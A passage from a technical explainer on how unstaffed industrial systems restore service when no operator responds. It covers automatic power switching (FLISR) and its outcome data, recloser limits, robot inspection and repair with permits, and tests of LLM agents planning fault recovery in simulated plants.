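Designers can avoid the worst of this by letting the calculation shorten the wait but never lengthen it. The tank could have a fixed limit of 25 minutes that drops to 20 when the flow doubles and stays there even if the next reading suggests more time. A stuck gauge would then leave the fixed limit in place. If the calculation shows early that operators will have less than 25 minutes, the system can warn them and call a second person at once, or act immediately if the default action is as harmless as closing a valve.

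The pipeline rule combines the two approaches but recalculates less often. The 30-minute maximum is fixed, but a company that uses automatic valves has to model its pipeline's flow to choose the pressure at which they close. If operating conditions change in a way that could affect the closing time, PHMSA requires a new model and new settings. Engineers can check those settings before they take effect, which is harder with a limit that software recalculates every second. For a terminal with two or three standard delivery rates, a tested limit for each rate may be enough if the system selects the limit from the measured flow rather than from what the operator entered at the start of the delivery.

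## Restoring service by automatic switching

When nobody answers, the system can sometimes repair a fault instead of only stopping the process. Some repairs need nobody on site because they consist entirely of commands, such as restarting a controller, starting a spare pump, or disconnecting a failed part and rerouting the flow. Electricity supply is the main example because power companies have used automatic switching long enough to measure its results.

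### Restarts and standby equipment

A watchdog timer restarts a frozen controller. The controller's software has to reset the timer every second or so, and if it doesn't, the timer reboots the controller. This works like a timed takeover, except that it is triggered when software, rather than a person, doesn't respond in time. After the reboot, the controller should read the actual positions of the valves before it sends any command, since its saved snapshot of them may be out of date.

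To change to a standby pump, the system detects low pressure, stops the failing pump, starts the spare and checks that the pressure recovers. This works only if the spare can start without an operator and the changeover is in automatic mode.

The container ship *Dali* lost power twice while leaving Baltimore on 26 March 2024, then struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, whose collapse killed six highway workers. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traces the first blackout to a loose signal wire, which opened a breaker and cut off a transformer. A second transformer could have taken over within 10 seconds, but its breakers were in manual mode, and the crew needed 58 seconds to restore power by hand. The NTSB considered the crew's response timely, so the extra 48 seconds resulted from the breakers being in manual mode.

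The second blackout happened because two generators were getting their fuel through a pump meant for flushing pipes. The pump had no standby and could not restart automatically, so it stayed off after the first blackout and the generators lost fuel pressure. An NTSB engineer testified that the lack of automatic restart meant using the pump this way broke the ship's classification requirements (ABC News, 2025). A standby generator did connect automatically in the second blackout, and power returned in about 30 seconds, according to the shipping magazine The Maritime Executive.

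Even equipment in automatic mode can start late. The *Dali*'s emergency generator took 70 seconds to connect, rather than the permitted maximum of 45, because a switch on its radiator damper did not signal that the damper was open. The NTSB found that automatic mode would not have prevented either blackout but would have given the crew more time. It recommended keeping the breakers in automatic except during manual operation or maintenance. A plant can enforce a similar rule by raising an alarm whenever standby equipment has been in manual mode longer than a set period.

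### Rerouting power around a fault

A feeder is a line that carries electricity from a substation to customers. If a tree falls on it, a breaker at the substation cuts off the whole feeder, although most of the line is undamaged. Fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) disconnects the damaged part and supplies the rest by another route.

Suppose a feeder has three sections, with 400, 300 and 500 customers (all figures invented):

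Substation A → breaker A → section 1 → switch 1 → section 2 → switch 2 → section 3 → tie switch → feeder B

The tie switch is normally open, so the two feeders run separately. A tree falls on section 2, and breaker A opens. The system then works through these steps:

1. **Locate the fault.** The short circuit drew a very large current from substation A. Sensors at breaker A and switch 1 registered it, but the sensor at switch 2 did not, so the fault lies between the two switches.
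2. **Isolate it.** The system opens switches 1 and 2 and waits for both to confirm.
3. **Restore the near side.** It closes breaker A, and the 400 customers in section 1 have power again.
4. **Check spare capacity.** Feeder B can carry 450 amps and is carrying 250. Section 3 drew 120 amps just before the fault, so the total would be 370.
5. **Close the tie switch.** Feeder B now supplies the 500 customers in section 3.
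6. **Verify.** The system checks that sections 1 and 3 have normal voltage, that feeder B is carrying about 370 amps and that section 2 is dead. It then sends the location of the fault to the operator.

Only the 300 customers in section 2 have to wait for a repair crew.

The system must open switch 2 before it closes the tie switch, or feeder B would supply the short circuit. A broken sensor could have the same effect. If the sensor at switch 1 failed to register the current, the system would place the fault in section 1, open switch 1 and supply sections 2 and 3 from feeder B. Breaker B would then trip, and feeder B's customers would lose power too. The software should therefore treat a missing signal as unknown and leave the tie switch open until it has located the fault.

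Automatic switching depends on communications that work while the grid is damaged. NSTAR, a Massachusetts utility, found that its radio network did not reach some of its new switches, and several utilities had trouble with batteries in the field. They concluded that the communication network has to be more resilient than the power lines it controls.

### The Department of Energy's evaluation

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) evaluates five utility groups that received federal grants. The groups reported 266 FLISR operations between April 2013 and March 2014. For each outage, the evaluation compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the technology. There was no control group, so the results depend on those estimates.

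The headline figures are about 270,000 fewer customers interrupted and 38 million fewer customer-minutes lost (a customer-minute is one customer without power for one minute). The detailed tables add up to about 208,000 customers and 18 million customer-minutes, so the headline figures presumably include outages missing from the tables. For the outages in the tables, FLISR reduced the number of customers interrupted by 45% and the customer-minutes lost by 51%.

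Some of the utilities let the system switch by itself, which usually took less than a minute. In other cases an operator had to validate the plan first, and switching could take five minutes or more. Full automation corresponds to level 7 on the ten-level scale and validation to level 5.

| Measure | Mode | Estimate without FLISR | Actual | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers interrupted | Operator validates | 230,388 | 148,917 | 35% |
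| Customers interrupted | Fully automatic | 231,799 | 104,781 | 55% |
| Customer-minutes lost | Operator validates | 15.0 million | 7.9 million | 47% |
| Customer-minutes lost | Fully automatic | 20.7 million | 9.8 million | 53% |

If the operator-validated cases had matched the automatic ones, about 45,000 fewer customers would have counted as interrupted that year, and customers would have lost about 840,000 fewer minutes of service in total. That averages less than four minutes for each customer in those outages, about the delay one would expect from waiting for an operator.

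The two groups differed in other ways, however. CenterPoint in Texas required validation, while Duke, Pepco and Southern ran automatically and NSTAR changed from one mode to the other during 2013. Without FLISR, outages would have lasted an estimated 89 minutes per customer in the automatic group and 65 in the validated group. The comparison therefore gives only a rough idea of the effect of waiting for validation, because some of the difference may come from the lines or the weather.

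### The five-minute threshold

Waiting appears to increase the number of customers counted as having a sustained outage much more than it increases total outage minutes, largely because the industry counts an outage as sustained only if it lasts at least five minutes. Suppose the repair on the invented feeder takes 90 minutes and everyone would have to wait for it without FLISR.

| Sections 1 and 3 get power back after | Customers counted as interrupted | Customer-minutes lost |
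|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 300 | 27,900 |
| 4 minutes | 300 | 30,600 |
| 6 minutes | 1,200 | 32,400 |
| 90 minutes, with the repair | 1,200 | 108,000 |

Restoring service in 6 minutes instead of 4 quadruples the number of customers interrupted but adds only 6% to the minutes lost. A utility whose regulator rewards it for fewer interruptions therefore has a strong reason to stop requiring the operator's approval, even if customers would hardly notice the difference. For a factory whose machines stop immediately, even the one-minute outage is a serious interruption.

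None of the five groups used a timed takeover, but this method could restore power in less time than the threshold. If the operator had three minutes to veto the plan and switching took another minute, the healthy sections would have power again after four minutes. Three minutes is too short for a proper diagnosis, but it may be enough for an operator to block the plan for a reason they already know, such as a crew working on the line.

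### What the operator's check adds

Delaying switching so that operators can review the plan is worthwhile only if they catch bad plans. In *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-making (IGRID)* (2016), Burnham, Stamber and colleagues gave six operators from a Vermont utility five simulated outages each, three with a restoration plan from the software and two without. Most operators used the plan only as a guide and did the switching themselves. The plans did not clearly shorten restoration times, and the operator with the most experience was the slowest.

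In one run, the software mistakenly offered a plan for a different outage, with switching at an unrelated location. The operator followed it and took several minutes to notice the mistake. One case can't give an error rate, but it shows that an approval step can let through a badly wrong plan. Burnham and colleagues conclude that people working manually always outperform the automation in complex outages. Six operators are far too few to establish this, especially as three of the 30 runs were invalid.

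NSTAR instead ran all 166 of its restoration loops with operator approval for a trial period, then made them automatic. Such a trial lets operators compare many of the software's plans with what they would have done, and lets the utility correct the software before removing the approval step. Georgia Power tested its software on a simulator, which it also used to train operators.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

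Utilities have since extended the technology to many more customers. Entergy's *Self-healing networks improve reliability for more than 500,000 customers* gives figures for the company, which supplies parts of four southern US states and has equipped about a quarter of its circuits with it.

| Period | Automatic operations | Interruptions avoided | Customer-minutes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 248 | 167,569 | 13.4 million |
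| 2025 | 293 | 188,792 | 24.3 million |
| Winter storm, January 2026 | 19 | More than 12,000 | 769,956 |

From 2024 to 2025, operations rose by 18%, but the minutes avoided rose by 81%. The time saved per interruption rose from 80 to 129 minutes, presumably because the 2025 outages would have lasted longer without automatic switching. A company can therefore report a much better year even if its switching has not improved.

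Duke Energy Florida says its self-healing technology avoided more than 280,000 extended outages in 2025, according to T&D World's *Duke Energy's Smart, Self-Healing Technology Avoids More Than 280,000 Extended Power Outages*. The company says the technology reduces the number of customers affected by as much as 75%. This is the most that switching can achieve on a feeder with four equal sections, because customers in the damaged section must wait for repairs. With n equal sections, the maximum is 1 − 1/n.

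These are the companies' own estimates of outages that did not happen. A comparison of outages over time does not need such estimates. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that annual outage minutes in normal operation at EPB, the utility in Chattanooga, Tennessee, fell by 43.5% after 2012, and credits the automation. But a fall over several years can also have other causes, such as better tree trimming.

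### Crews on the line

The most dangerous failure of automatic switching is energising a line that somebody is repairing. A crew in section 2 of the hypothetical feeder could receive a fatal shock from either side, because closing switch 2 would bring in power from feeder B.

The main safeguard is a tag, which the control room places on every switch that could supply the section. While the tag is on, neither an operator nor the software can close the switch. The switch should store the tag so that it survives a server restart. The crew also locks the switches open where possible, tests that the line is dead, and earths it so that a breaker trips if the line is energised by mistake.

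Fast switching puts fewer repair crews at risk. If the system finishes within a minute, no crew sent to that fault can have arrived yet, and only crews already working nearby are in danger. The longer the system waits, the more likely it is that somebody is at the line. A restoration plan should therefore expire after a few minutes. After that, the switch must stay open unless an operator who has spoken to the crews approves closing it.

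### Overloading the neighbouring feeder

The capacity check uses the load from before the fault because the disconnected section draws nothing afterwards. But customers may draw more when power returns than they did before the fault. After a long outage, heaters and air conditioners that normally run at different times all start together. If section 3 drew double its earlier 120 amps, feeder B would carry 490 amps, 40 more than its limit, and its breaker might trip, cutting off feeder B's own customers as well.

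The system therefore needs a margin that grows with the length of the outage. The margin also has to allow for the evening peak, since the repair may last that long. If there is not enough capacity for the whole section, the system can restore part of it, provided a switch is in the right place. It should keep measuring after the transfer and disconnect the added section if feeder B approaches its limit.

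Storms add another risk, because the neighbouring feeder may fail next. In a model by Burnham and colleagues, the software reroutes power around one fault onto a line where a second fault then occurs. An operator who waits 40 minutes for the storm to pass does better, because two crews can then repair the faults at the same time. The model's times are invented, so it cannot show how often waiting is right. A utility could still require approval for transfers after several faults in quick succession.

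### Limits on repeated attempts

Many faults on overhead lines are temporary, for example when a branch touches the wires and falls away. Utilities therefore use reclosers, breakers that switch the line back on after a short pause. If the fault is still there, the recloser opens again, and after a few failed attempts it locks out, staying open until a person resets it. Each attempt on a permanent fault sends another surge of current through the fault, which can burn equipment or start a fire.

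A short calculation shows why the limit should be low. Suppose 80% of faults are temporary, and each attempt has a 75% chance of finding that a temporary fault has gone (both figures invented). After k failed attempts, the probability that the fault is permanent is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25^k)

| Failed attempts | Probability that the fault is permanent | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
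| 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% |
| 2 | 80% | 15% |
| 3 | 94% | 4% |

A fourth attempt would almost certainly fail, so it is hard to justify even if each attempt does little damage. In dry weather, even the first attempt may be too risky because a spark could start a wildfire.

Successful restarts can be more deceptive, because each one seems to show that the problem has gone. A pump with a failing bearing may trip, restart and run for a week, then for a day, then for an hour. The day before the *Dali* hit the bridge, the flushing pump had caused a blackout in port by failing to restart. The crew restored power, and the ship sailed with the same pump arrangement.

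The system should therefore also count restarts over a longer period, and a successful restart should not clear the count. For example, a rule for a pump might allow two automatic restarts in an hour and five in a month. After the third restart in a month, the system would order an inspection but keep the pump running. Once either limit was reached, it would start the standby pump and lock out the faulty one until a technician found the cause. If there were no standby pump, the system would go to the safe state.

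## Sending a robot to inspect or repair

Switching cannot free a jammed valve or stop a leaking joint. Those repairs need a person or machine at the equipment to push, turn or grip it, and at an unstaffed site the nearest technician may be hours away. In the invented tank example, the backup valve has closed and the level has stopped rising, but the inlet valve is still stuck and the terminal can't take deliveries. A robot kept on site could inspect the valve and perhaps free it.

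No company or regulator appears to have published a case in which a robot began a physical repair because an operator had not answered. In the documented cases, people approve the mission, drive the robot by remote control, or leave it to do routine work such as mowing. A timed takeover ending in a robot repair would have to combine steps that so far exist separately, some of which work much better than others.

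### The dispatch in ten steps

The table lists the steps in sending a hypothetical robot to the stuck inlet valve. Nearly every step has a condition that ends the job, because a robot that continues after a failed step can make the fault worse.

| Step | At the tank | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open a work order | Record the fault, the valve's number and the evidence | Somebody is already working on that valve |
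| 2. Check the robot | Battery, tool, reach, and certification for flammable vapour | The job is outside what the robot has done in tests |
| 3. Isolate the equipment | Stop the delivery pump and secure the backup valve shut | Nothing proves that the valve is shut |
| 4. Clear people | Check the gate, the permits and the cameras, then sound a warning | Anyone might be inside |
| 5. Travel | Drive to the tank | The route is blocked or the link fails |
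| 6. Inspect | Read the valve's label and look for leaks | It is the wrong valve, or it is leaking |
| 7. Act | Turn the handwheel, with a limit on force | The force reaches the limit |
| 8. Verify | Compare the position switch with the camera image | They disagree |
| 9. Record | Save the video, forces and readings | (Keep a copy on the robot if the upload fails) |
| 10. Fall back | Back away, leave the backup valve shut and call a technician | |

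The flow meter cannot be used to verify this repair, because the closed backup valve keeps the flow at zero whether or not the inlet valve has moved. The position switch is also unreliable, since it may be the part that failed. The camera is therefore the only check until someone opens the backup valve slightly and watches the meter, and a person should decide when to do that.

Checking the robot means comparing the job with the conditions in which the robot has worked before. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a study of how to test robot arms before deployment, gives limits for one pick-and-place arm. The object should weigh less than 0.94 kg, and the friction coefficient should be above 0.49. But the arm succeeds only half the time at a coefficient of 0.49, so a repair would need a stricter limit.

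*ROBOGATE* also recommends tracking the success rate over the last 100 cycles, with a warning if it drops by 5% and a critical alert at 10%. A factory arm can complete 100 cycles in a few hours, but a robot that turns a valve twice a year would need 50 years. Its owner has to schedule drills to find out whether it still works.

A robot can fail before it reaches the equipment it was sent to inspect or repair. Schulze and colleagues (2025) tested a wheeled robot that had to pass closed doors and use lifts in an elderly-care facility and a university building. According to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), it completed 88.6% of 79 missions at one site and 80.0% of 40 at the other, so about one mission in seven failed overall. These rates may not carry over to a fuel terminal, which has fewer doors but more exposure to rain.

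### A valve in a German chemical plant

In the best-documented case of a robot turning a valve in a real industrial emergency, people drove the robot from start to finish. Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026), some of whom took part in the mission, describe it in *Lessons from the Field*.

Two weeks after a fire at the plant in November 2024, a highly explosive gas was found in a damaged reactor. The plan was to let in an inert gas by turning a valve beside the reactor at least 45 degrees. Condensate inside the reactor might have detonated when the valve moved. The site halted production and set a safety radius of about 200 m.

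The team first rehearsed on a similar valve in another building. The robot could reach it only in a position where it might tip over, so the company's locksmith shop made an extension for the arm. A loop of metal rope at the end of the extension could pull the lever without a precise grip. The team fixed the tool firmly to the gripper because dropping it could have set off the explosion.

The drivers needed about ten minutes to get the robot through the dark building to the valve. A member of the plant's crisis team watched the camera images with them, confirmed that it was the right reactor and helped identify the valve. Once the valve was open, a drone outside filmed a flow meter, which showed that the inert gas was flowing. The flow reading was a better check than the valve's position alone, because a pipe can be blocked even when its valve is open.

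The team had to leave behind the robot's research module, which had sensors and driving aids. The module needed Wi-Fi, which nobody could set up over that distance in time, and it had no protection from the corrosive air. A second drone, meant to give the drivers another view from inside the building, had to turn back because its radio signal could not get through. The mission also damaged the robot's seals and tracks.

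This mission succeeded in large part because the plant's staff knew which valve to turn and the team had time to build a tool and practise with it beforehand. A system that sends a robot at 3:00 am has none of these advantages unless engineers have prepared it for each valve.

### Permits and padlocks

Permits to work and lockout protect people who work on industrial equipment. A permit to work is a document in which the person responsible for the plant authorises one job, at one place, for a limited time, and lists the hazards and precautions. In a lockout, the worker closes the valve or opens the switch that feeds the equipment, secures it with a personal padlock, tries to start the equipment to prove that it is dead, and keeps the key until the job is over.

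Both precautions are still needed when a robot does the work, even though it has no life to protect. If it loosens a joint on a pipe that still holds pressure, fuel sprays out just as it would for a human fitter. The robot is also moving machinery, so a technician needs to lock it out before working in its area, for instance by padlocking it into its dock.

The dispatch software needs to read the site's permits too. If a technician already has a permit for the inlet valve, the robot should stay where it is. A camera that looks for padlocks is a useful second check, but dirt or darkness could hide one.

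On a staffed site, a supervisor can fit the padlock and keep the key until the robot returns, but the terminal has nobody to do this. The system can close the backup valve by remote command, but the same software could open it again by mistake. An interlock wired at the terminal could keep the valve shut whenever the robot is out of its dock. This is better than a command alone but weaker than a padlock, because a wiring fault can defeat it and nobody has tested whether the pipe is empty.

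Jobs that open the equipment should therefore wait for a person. A robot can still look, measure and turn an external handle. When the handle shuts off a leak, turning it is the isolation step, so requiring lockout first would make no sense.

Somebody also has to sign the permit, and for an unanswered alarm the owner would have to do so in advance. The permit would name the robot, list the valves it covers, and apply only when no other permit is open and nobody is on site. It should expire after about a month to force a review. It can cover only the hazards the signer foresaw, and hardly anyone would have foreseen the explosive condensate that a fire left at the German plant.

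People are easiest to clear from a robot's work area when walls enclose it. CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, describes Bots2ReC, a project to remove asbestos with robots. Workers first clear out the furniture and seal off the site, and the project team expected existing technology to be safe enough for automated work after that. A terminal is not enclosed this way, and its gate records miss a contractor who followed a colleague through, so the robot also has to move slowly and stop when it detects a person.

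### Patrols, mowing and cleaning

Robots are most advanced in jobs that don't require opening the equipment and that they can repeat if something goes wrong. A patrol robot that misses a leak may find it on the next round, and a false alarm wastes a technician's trip to check.

Robotic mowers are in regular service. SMAUT Technology builds mowers that work without an operator on site, mainly in solar parks. Its chief executive says they maintain more than 80,000 hectares a year, according to CoordinaTEF's *Mowing Robots That Find Their Way Under Solar Panels*. The company is still developing navigation for places where satellite positioning fails, such as under the panels.

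B&I's *Roboterhund spürt Leckagen auf* reports that Mercedes-Benz is introducing a robot dog called Aris to detect leaks at its van factory in Düsseldorf. The company hopes to reduce energy losses and free its maintenance staff for other work.

Other inspection robots are in trials:

- Iberdrola, a Spanish power company, was testing a robot called Antecursor II at its Villarino solar plant in March 2024. The robot connects by satellite, so distance from a phone mast matters less, according to Iberdrola (2024).
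- CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has completed trials of robots that drive themselves around solar plants and look for hot spots, damage and loose parts. The design originally came from mining, as PV Tech's *CSIRO's thermal-sensing robots detect solar module faults in landmark Australian trial* (2026) explains.
- Sisteplant, a Spanish engineering company, is putting its R-Bot software through 12 months of tests at a public research centre near Madrid. The software coordinates robots, drones and cameras and turns their data into notices, and people decide what to do about them.

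Sisteplant expects R-Bot to cut inspection costs by up to 50% and human work in dangerous areas by 90%, according to El Español's *La alianza española que pretende revolucionar la inspección y el mantenimiento*, but the tests have not finished. The tests are more useful to an owner than these forecasts because they cover how the robot behaves when it loses its connection. A robot meant to respond to unanswered alarms has to handle a lost connection, since that may be why nobody answered.

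Owners whose technicians travel by helicopter have the most to gain from robots. Aker BP, a Norwegian oil company, is building three platforms in its Yggdrasil field, more than 150 km offshore, and plans to start production in 2027. Two will normally have nobody on board. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, which supplies the project's control systems, is cautious even though a supplier has good reason to promise more. He writes in the trade magazine POWER that operators should keep final authority and that fully autonomous operation remains a long-term vision.

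### TALOS

TALOS, a three-year project in the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, is closer to a full dispatch system than these trials are. It covers solar plants on land in Spain, on water in Portugal and on farmland in the Netherlands. The energy company EDP coordinates it, with around 15 partners and a budget of €10.5 million.

The system starts with readings from the plant's monitoring system and from inspection robots. A digital twin, a simulation of the plant, predicts how much power each part should be producing, and a shortfall suggests a fault. Software then ranks the possible jobs by the energy or money at stake. A coordination tool assigns them to machines, including drones, a mower and several cleaning robots.

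Sources differ on who makes the final decision to start the work. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the project up to March 2025, says the coordination tool will schedule and trigger the cleaning and mowing. But Green Savers' *Alqueva integra projeto europeu que testa robôs para manutenção de centrais solares* (2026) reports that the final decision stays with the operators. Enlit's *From manual to autonomous* (2025) also mentions human supervision of the robots. The two versions are compatible if the tool prepares a mission and starts it once an operator agrees.

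That would make TALOS an example of management by consent, which suits solar panels because waiting costs little. Suppose dirt cuts the output of a 10-megawatt plant by 5%, the plant produces the equivalent of five hours at full power each day, and electricity sells for $50 per megawatt-hour (all figures invented). A day's delay loses 2.5 megawatt-hours, or $125. If a request goes unanswered at night, the plant loses nothing. The cleaning robot for land sites weighs 12 tonnes, so an owner would much rather lose $125 than send it out while someone is working between the rows.

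EDP's Daniel Albuquerque said in the EU Energy Projects Podcast's *How TALOS is revolutionising PV management with robotics* (2026) that many solar plants have poor internet connections, which makes it hard to operate a robot safely. The rows of panels also look alike, so a robot can't easily tell which row it is in. He called this "a true nightmare" for autonomous work. Some sites also need a different robot. The floating plant uses an 80 kg robot that crawls over the panels, because the 12-tonne machine can't go there.

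By late May 2026 the partners had tested most of the machines one at a time, and they planned to run them together in May and June. Enlit's article, by the project's communications officer, says, without giving a number, that early tests substantially reduced routine manual work. The figures on CORDIS, including a 90% reduction in workers' exposure to risk, are results the project expects to achieve.

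The jobs CORDIS lists are inspection, cleaning, mowing and fault detection. If the software found a failed inverter (the device that turns the panels' current into grid current), a technician would presumably still have to replace it.

### Repairs that take something apart

Replacing a part is much harder for a robot than driving past it with a camera. In *Maintenance automation* (Friedrich, Gulde and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory robot had to exchange a small valve by removing two screws and an air hose, lifting the valve out, and reversing these steps to fit the replacement. The robot planned the sequence itself and succeeded without help in four of five runs, which took about nine minutes each.

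Five runs are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the true rate could be anywhere between about 28% and 99%. Across all four tasks tested, the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 runs. The screw-handling tool, which dropped screws, caused two of the three failures, and a noisy force sensor caused the third. The planning software caused none.

If a robot reached the valve as often as the one in the doors-and-lifts tests, and then succeeded in 80% of the repairs it attempted, it would complete about 69% of its jobs. The two rates come from different robots in different places, so the 69% is only an illustration. Still, an owner should expect to use the fallback often.

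Robots have improved since Friedrich and colleagues wrote their paper in 2022. They left open what a robot should do when wear or corrosion prevents a part from coming loose, and the stuck valve at the tank poses that problem. In a later demonstration, *SPIRIT* (2026), a robot grasped and turned an industrial valve, but the paper explicitly does not claim to solve an industrial problem. According to *The Robot Data Factory* (2026), the general difficulty is that industry often has to get from one successful demonstration to a robot that can do the job repeatedly.

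Robots have done better at narrower jobs. Gas companies use remotely controlled machines to seal joints inside old iron mains, and wind farm contractors use robots to repair the edges of turbine blades. In both cases a crew brings the machine, sets it up and runs it. The robot saves the crew some digging or climbing, but the crew still has to decide to make the trip.

Data centres ought to be easier for robots because they have flat floors and identical racks. Their most established robots move tape cartridges inside purpose-built cabinets, which is storage work more than repair. When a server fails, the usual response is to move its work to another machine. This restores the service, so there is little reason to send a robot quickly, and the hardware can be replaced later.

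### REPAIR

Some industrial maintenance still lacks dependable robots, even when it requires no disassembly. On 10 September 2026 the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) in Texas launched a consortium called REPAIR to develop robots that find corrosion, remove it and apply a new protective coating. SwRI (2026) announced that the work will begin with offshore oil and gas rigs, then extend to petrochemical plants, energy infrastructure and ships.

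Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) has already helped develop a 50-foot-tall robot that strips paint from aircraft with a laser. An aircraft can be parked in front of the machine, but a robot on a rig would have to work in salt spray and reach around fixed pipes and beams. SwRI's *Robotic Engineering for Paint and Industrial Renewal (REPAIR) Consortium* says that companies find surface maintenance increasingly hard to staff and that the work needs reliable, efficient and scalable robots. SwRI is recruiting members, so it has an interest in stressing the need, but asset owners would be unlikely to pay for shared early-stage research if they could already buy a robot that did the job.

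Corrosion also develops over months or years, so these robots can wait for approval. REPAIR might still help with urgent repairs later, because getting a robot through dense steelwork to a corroded pipe involves many of the same access problems as getting it to a stuck valve.

### Sending the robot before anyone answers

At the tank, a robot's most urgent job would be to close the backup valve manually if the remote command failed. With the 25-minute wait, the system would detect that failure at about minute 30. A robot that needed 22 minutes to travel and close the valve would finish at about minute 52, two minutes after the overflow (leaving aside the safety trip).

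Like any slow default action, sending a robot has to start during the wait, but the robot need not touch anything yet. If it leaves at minute 2, when the system confirms the fault, and the journey takes 14 minutes, it reaches the valve at minute 16. It can show the operator whether the valve is leaking or whether a technician is already there, the kind of information a timed takeover otherwise lacks. If the command then fails at minute 30, the robot does the remaining eight minutes of work and finishes at minute 38. If the alarm is false, the early start means one wasted trip.

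Travel and inspection could therefore start automatically if the area is clear and the robot cannot ignite fuel vapour. Touching the equipment should normally need approval. The owner could make an exception for a few external handles that shut off a flow, if the robot has practised on each one and a signed permit covers the job.

The exception should not extend to freeing the stuck inlet valve, because that repair only restores deliveries and can wait for a technician.

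## Letting an AI agent plan the recovery

Engineers chose every automatic action described so far before the fault happened. Choosing in advance becomes impractical when faults combine. A plant with 20 parts that can fail has 190 possible pairs of failures and 1,140 groups of three, and the right response may also depend on what the plant was doing at the time. Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* that the same symptom can have several causes that need different remedies. Nobody can write a procedure for every case, so operators have to work out some responses from diagrams, limits and recent readings.

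Vyas, Gill and colleagues at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg have tested whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, can do part of this work. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), they advise against using an agent where simple rules already cover the problem, where the possible faults are few, or where the process needs a response within milliseconds.

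By that standard, the terminal owner does not need an agent to close the backup valve. An agent might help if the backup valve failed too. The remaining choices could include stopping the supplier's pump or diverting the fuel, and the best one would depend on which tanks had room and what was in them.

### Plan, check and try again

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) describe the fullest version of the design in *From Detection to Action*. One of their test plants is a simulated mixing unit, in which a pump empties three tanks into a fourth and a bypass pump can do the same job. If the main pump fails, the software works through these steps:

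1. **Monitor.** Conventional detection software identifies the fault. This step does not use an LLM.
2. **Plan.** An LLM receives the fault and an extract from a database of the plant's equipment, operating states and limits. It picks the next state, such as emptying a tank through the bypass.
3. **Choose commands.** A second LLM agent lists the valves to open and the pump to start.
4. **Simulate.** A digital twin runs those commands with the fault present.
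5. **Check.** Fixed rules test whether the simulated plant reached the intended state without breaking a limit or an interlock.
6. **Try again or give up.** If the plan fails, the reason for the rejection goes into the next prompt. When the attempts or the time run out, control passes to a fallback that engineers designed.

The check can use rules alone, which is fast and takes little computing power. At the tank, rules could reject a plan that names a valve the terminal doesn't have. They might still accept a plan to divert the fuel to a second tank that is nearly full, because the pipe and the valves exist. A simulation would show the second tank overflowing, but it takes longer, which leaves time for fewer attempts.

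No person approves the plan in this design. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues says that the LLM never holds execution authority, but this means only that its commands must pass the checker before the plant carries them out. The design is at level 7 or higher on the ten-level scale, and unlike a timed takeover, it gives nobody a chance to object.

### Results on two simulated plants

Vyas and colleagues tested five faults on the mixing unit and three on the other plant, a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. They ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models.

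| Plant | Model | Successful runs | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit | GPT-4.1-mini | 50 of 50 | 33 s |
| Mixing unit | GPT-4o-mini | 41 of 50 | 42 s |
| Reactor | GPT-4.1-mini | 28 of 30 | 52 s |
| Reactor | GPT-4o-mini | 23 of 30 | 43 s |

The published totals for the mixing unit are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, presumably because they include ten runs without a fault. Leaving those runs out lowers GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 85% to 82%.

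GPT-4.1-mini needed no second attempts on the mixing unit. GPT-4o-mini's failures there came from two faults. When the main pump was wearing out, it correctly started the bypass equipment but often also switched on the worn pump. For this fault, 71 of its 184 activations were unnecessary. When a sensor failed, it sometimes chose the bypass even though the normal route still worked. On the reactor, GPT-4o-mini solved only four of ten runs in which the cooling valve had stuck nearly closed. GPT-4.1-mini solved all ten, after about two retries on average.

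Retrying corrected only some mistakes. In the stuck-valve runs, GPT-4o-mini never recovered once the checker had rejected its first proposal. It kept suggesting settings that the simulation rejected until it reached the limit of five retries. The checker did keep those settings from reaching the simulated plant.

Fifty successes in 50 runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, assuming the runs were independent. GPT-4.1-mini failed in about 7% of the reactor runs, which looks similar to the one-in-ten allowance for human operators. The experiments assumed that the monitoring software had already identified the fault, and the operator drills described earlier had the same weakness. Neither therefore tested diagnosis, which is the difficult part of dealing with a fault at night.

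### Earlier tests

The first joint paper, by Gill and colleagues, covered a single fault, a clogged pipe in a simulated mixing unit. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini got between 12 and 15 of the 15 expected actions right, depending on how the prompt described the plant. GPT-4o did best with a plain-text description, getting all 15 right after one retry. When the prompt used the plant's simulation code instead, it missed three pump actions and needed six retries.

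That paper is also inconsistent about what happens when the retries run out. In the text, a safety system takes over, but in the published outline of the program, the last rejected action goes to the plant anyway. This could do no harm in the simulated plant, but it could in a real one, so a buyer should test what the software does after its final failed attempt.

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested planning in isolation. They generated random maps of operating states, 20 at each of ten sizes, and asked three models for a route from a faulty state to a normal one. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route every time within five retries. Llama 3.2, a small model running on a local computer, solved five of the 20 largest maps, which had 25 states and 300 connections, on its first attempt and only one more with retries. It often repeated a rejected route,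 despite instructions not to.

This test shows whether a model can follow instructions and use feedback, but it does not show that a plant needs an LLM for the task. An ordinary search program would find the shortest route on such a small map every time, while GPT-4o's routes were up to half a step longer on average.

### A second model as the judge

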